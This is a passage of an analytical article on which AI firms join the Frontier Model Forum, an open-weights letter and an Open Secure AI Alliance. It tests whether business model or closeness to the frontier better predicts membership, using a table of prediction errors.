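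A common threat may also matter, as it did for IBM in 1988. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are close rivals, but all want to stop Chinese developers from copying their models, and they have used the Forum to share information about such copying. Google and OpenAI saw no conflict between sharing this information and signing the letter, which defends training on another model's outputs as a widely used technique but accepts that unlawful copying is a legitimate concern.

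### Business model or closeness to the frontier

Two simple rules make predictions about the ten firms in the table. The business-model rule predicts that firms whose main AI product is access to their own closed models (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) will join the Forum and avoid the open groups, while the other six will do the reverse. The frontier rule predicts that firms counted as close to the frontier (the six Forum members and xAI) will join the Forum and avoid the open groups, while IBM, Mistral and Nvidia will do the reverse.

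| Group | Errors under the business-model rule | Errors under the frontier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 4 | 1 |
| Open-weights letter | 3 | 6 |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | 2 | 3 |

Closeness to the frontier predicts Forum membership much better than business model does, as expected for a group with a capability test. Business model better predicts who signed the letter, but predicting that everyone signed would produce only one error.

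The comparison depends on how a few firms are classified. Microsoft and Amazon count as close to the frontier partly because the Forum admitted them, and both depend heavily on models that other firms developed. If they are moved to the other group, the frontier rule makes three errors for the Forum, four for the letter and one for the Open Secure AI Alliance, so it then does better than the other rule on the Alliance. If Meta is also counted as a closed developer, the two rules pick out the same five firms, and no membership list can show which rule is better. Most Western firms near the frontier sell closed models, so any test of one explanation is largely a test of the other.

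Business model seems to influence which firms put work into open tools, but it is a poor guide to which firms join a safety coalition, and there is little sign of two rival blocs. A firm can support the Forum, the letter and the Open Secure AI Alliance at once, because the Forum deals with severe risks from the most capable models, the letter was meant to influence American policy, and the Alliance builds tools for cyber defence. Anthropic was isolated over the letter, but only on that subject. In the same week, Amodei joined employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in signing a petition that asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of frontier AI.

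The groups could still become rivals if governments had to choose between their members' demands. A rule requiring every highly capable model to pass a safety test before release, which Amodei supports, might keep some open models off the market, because nobody can withdraw weights after publishing them. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to both the Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance, would then have to choose which group to support.
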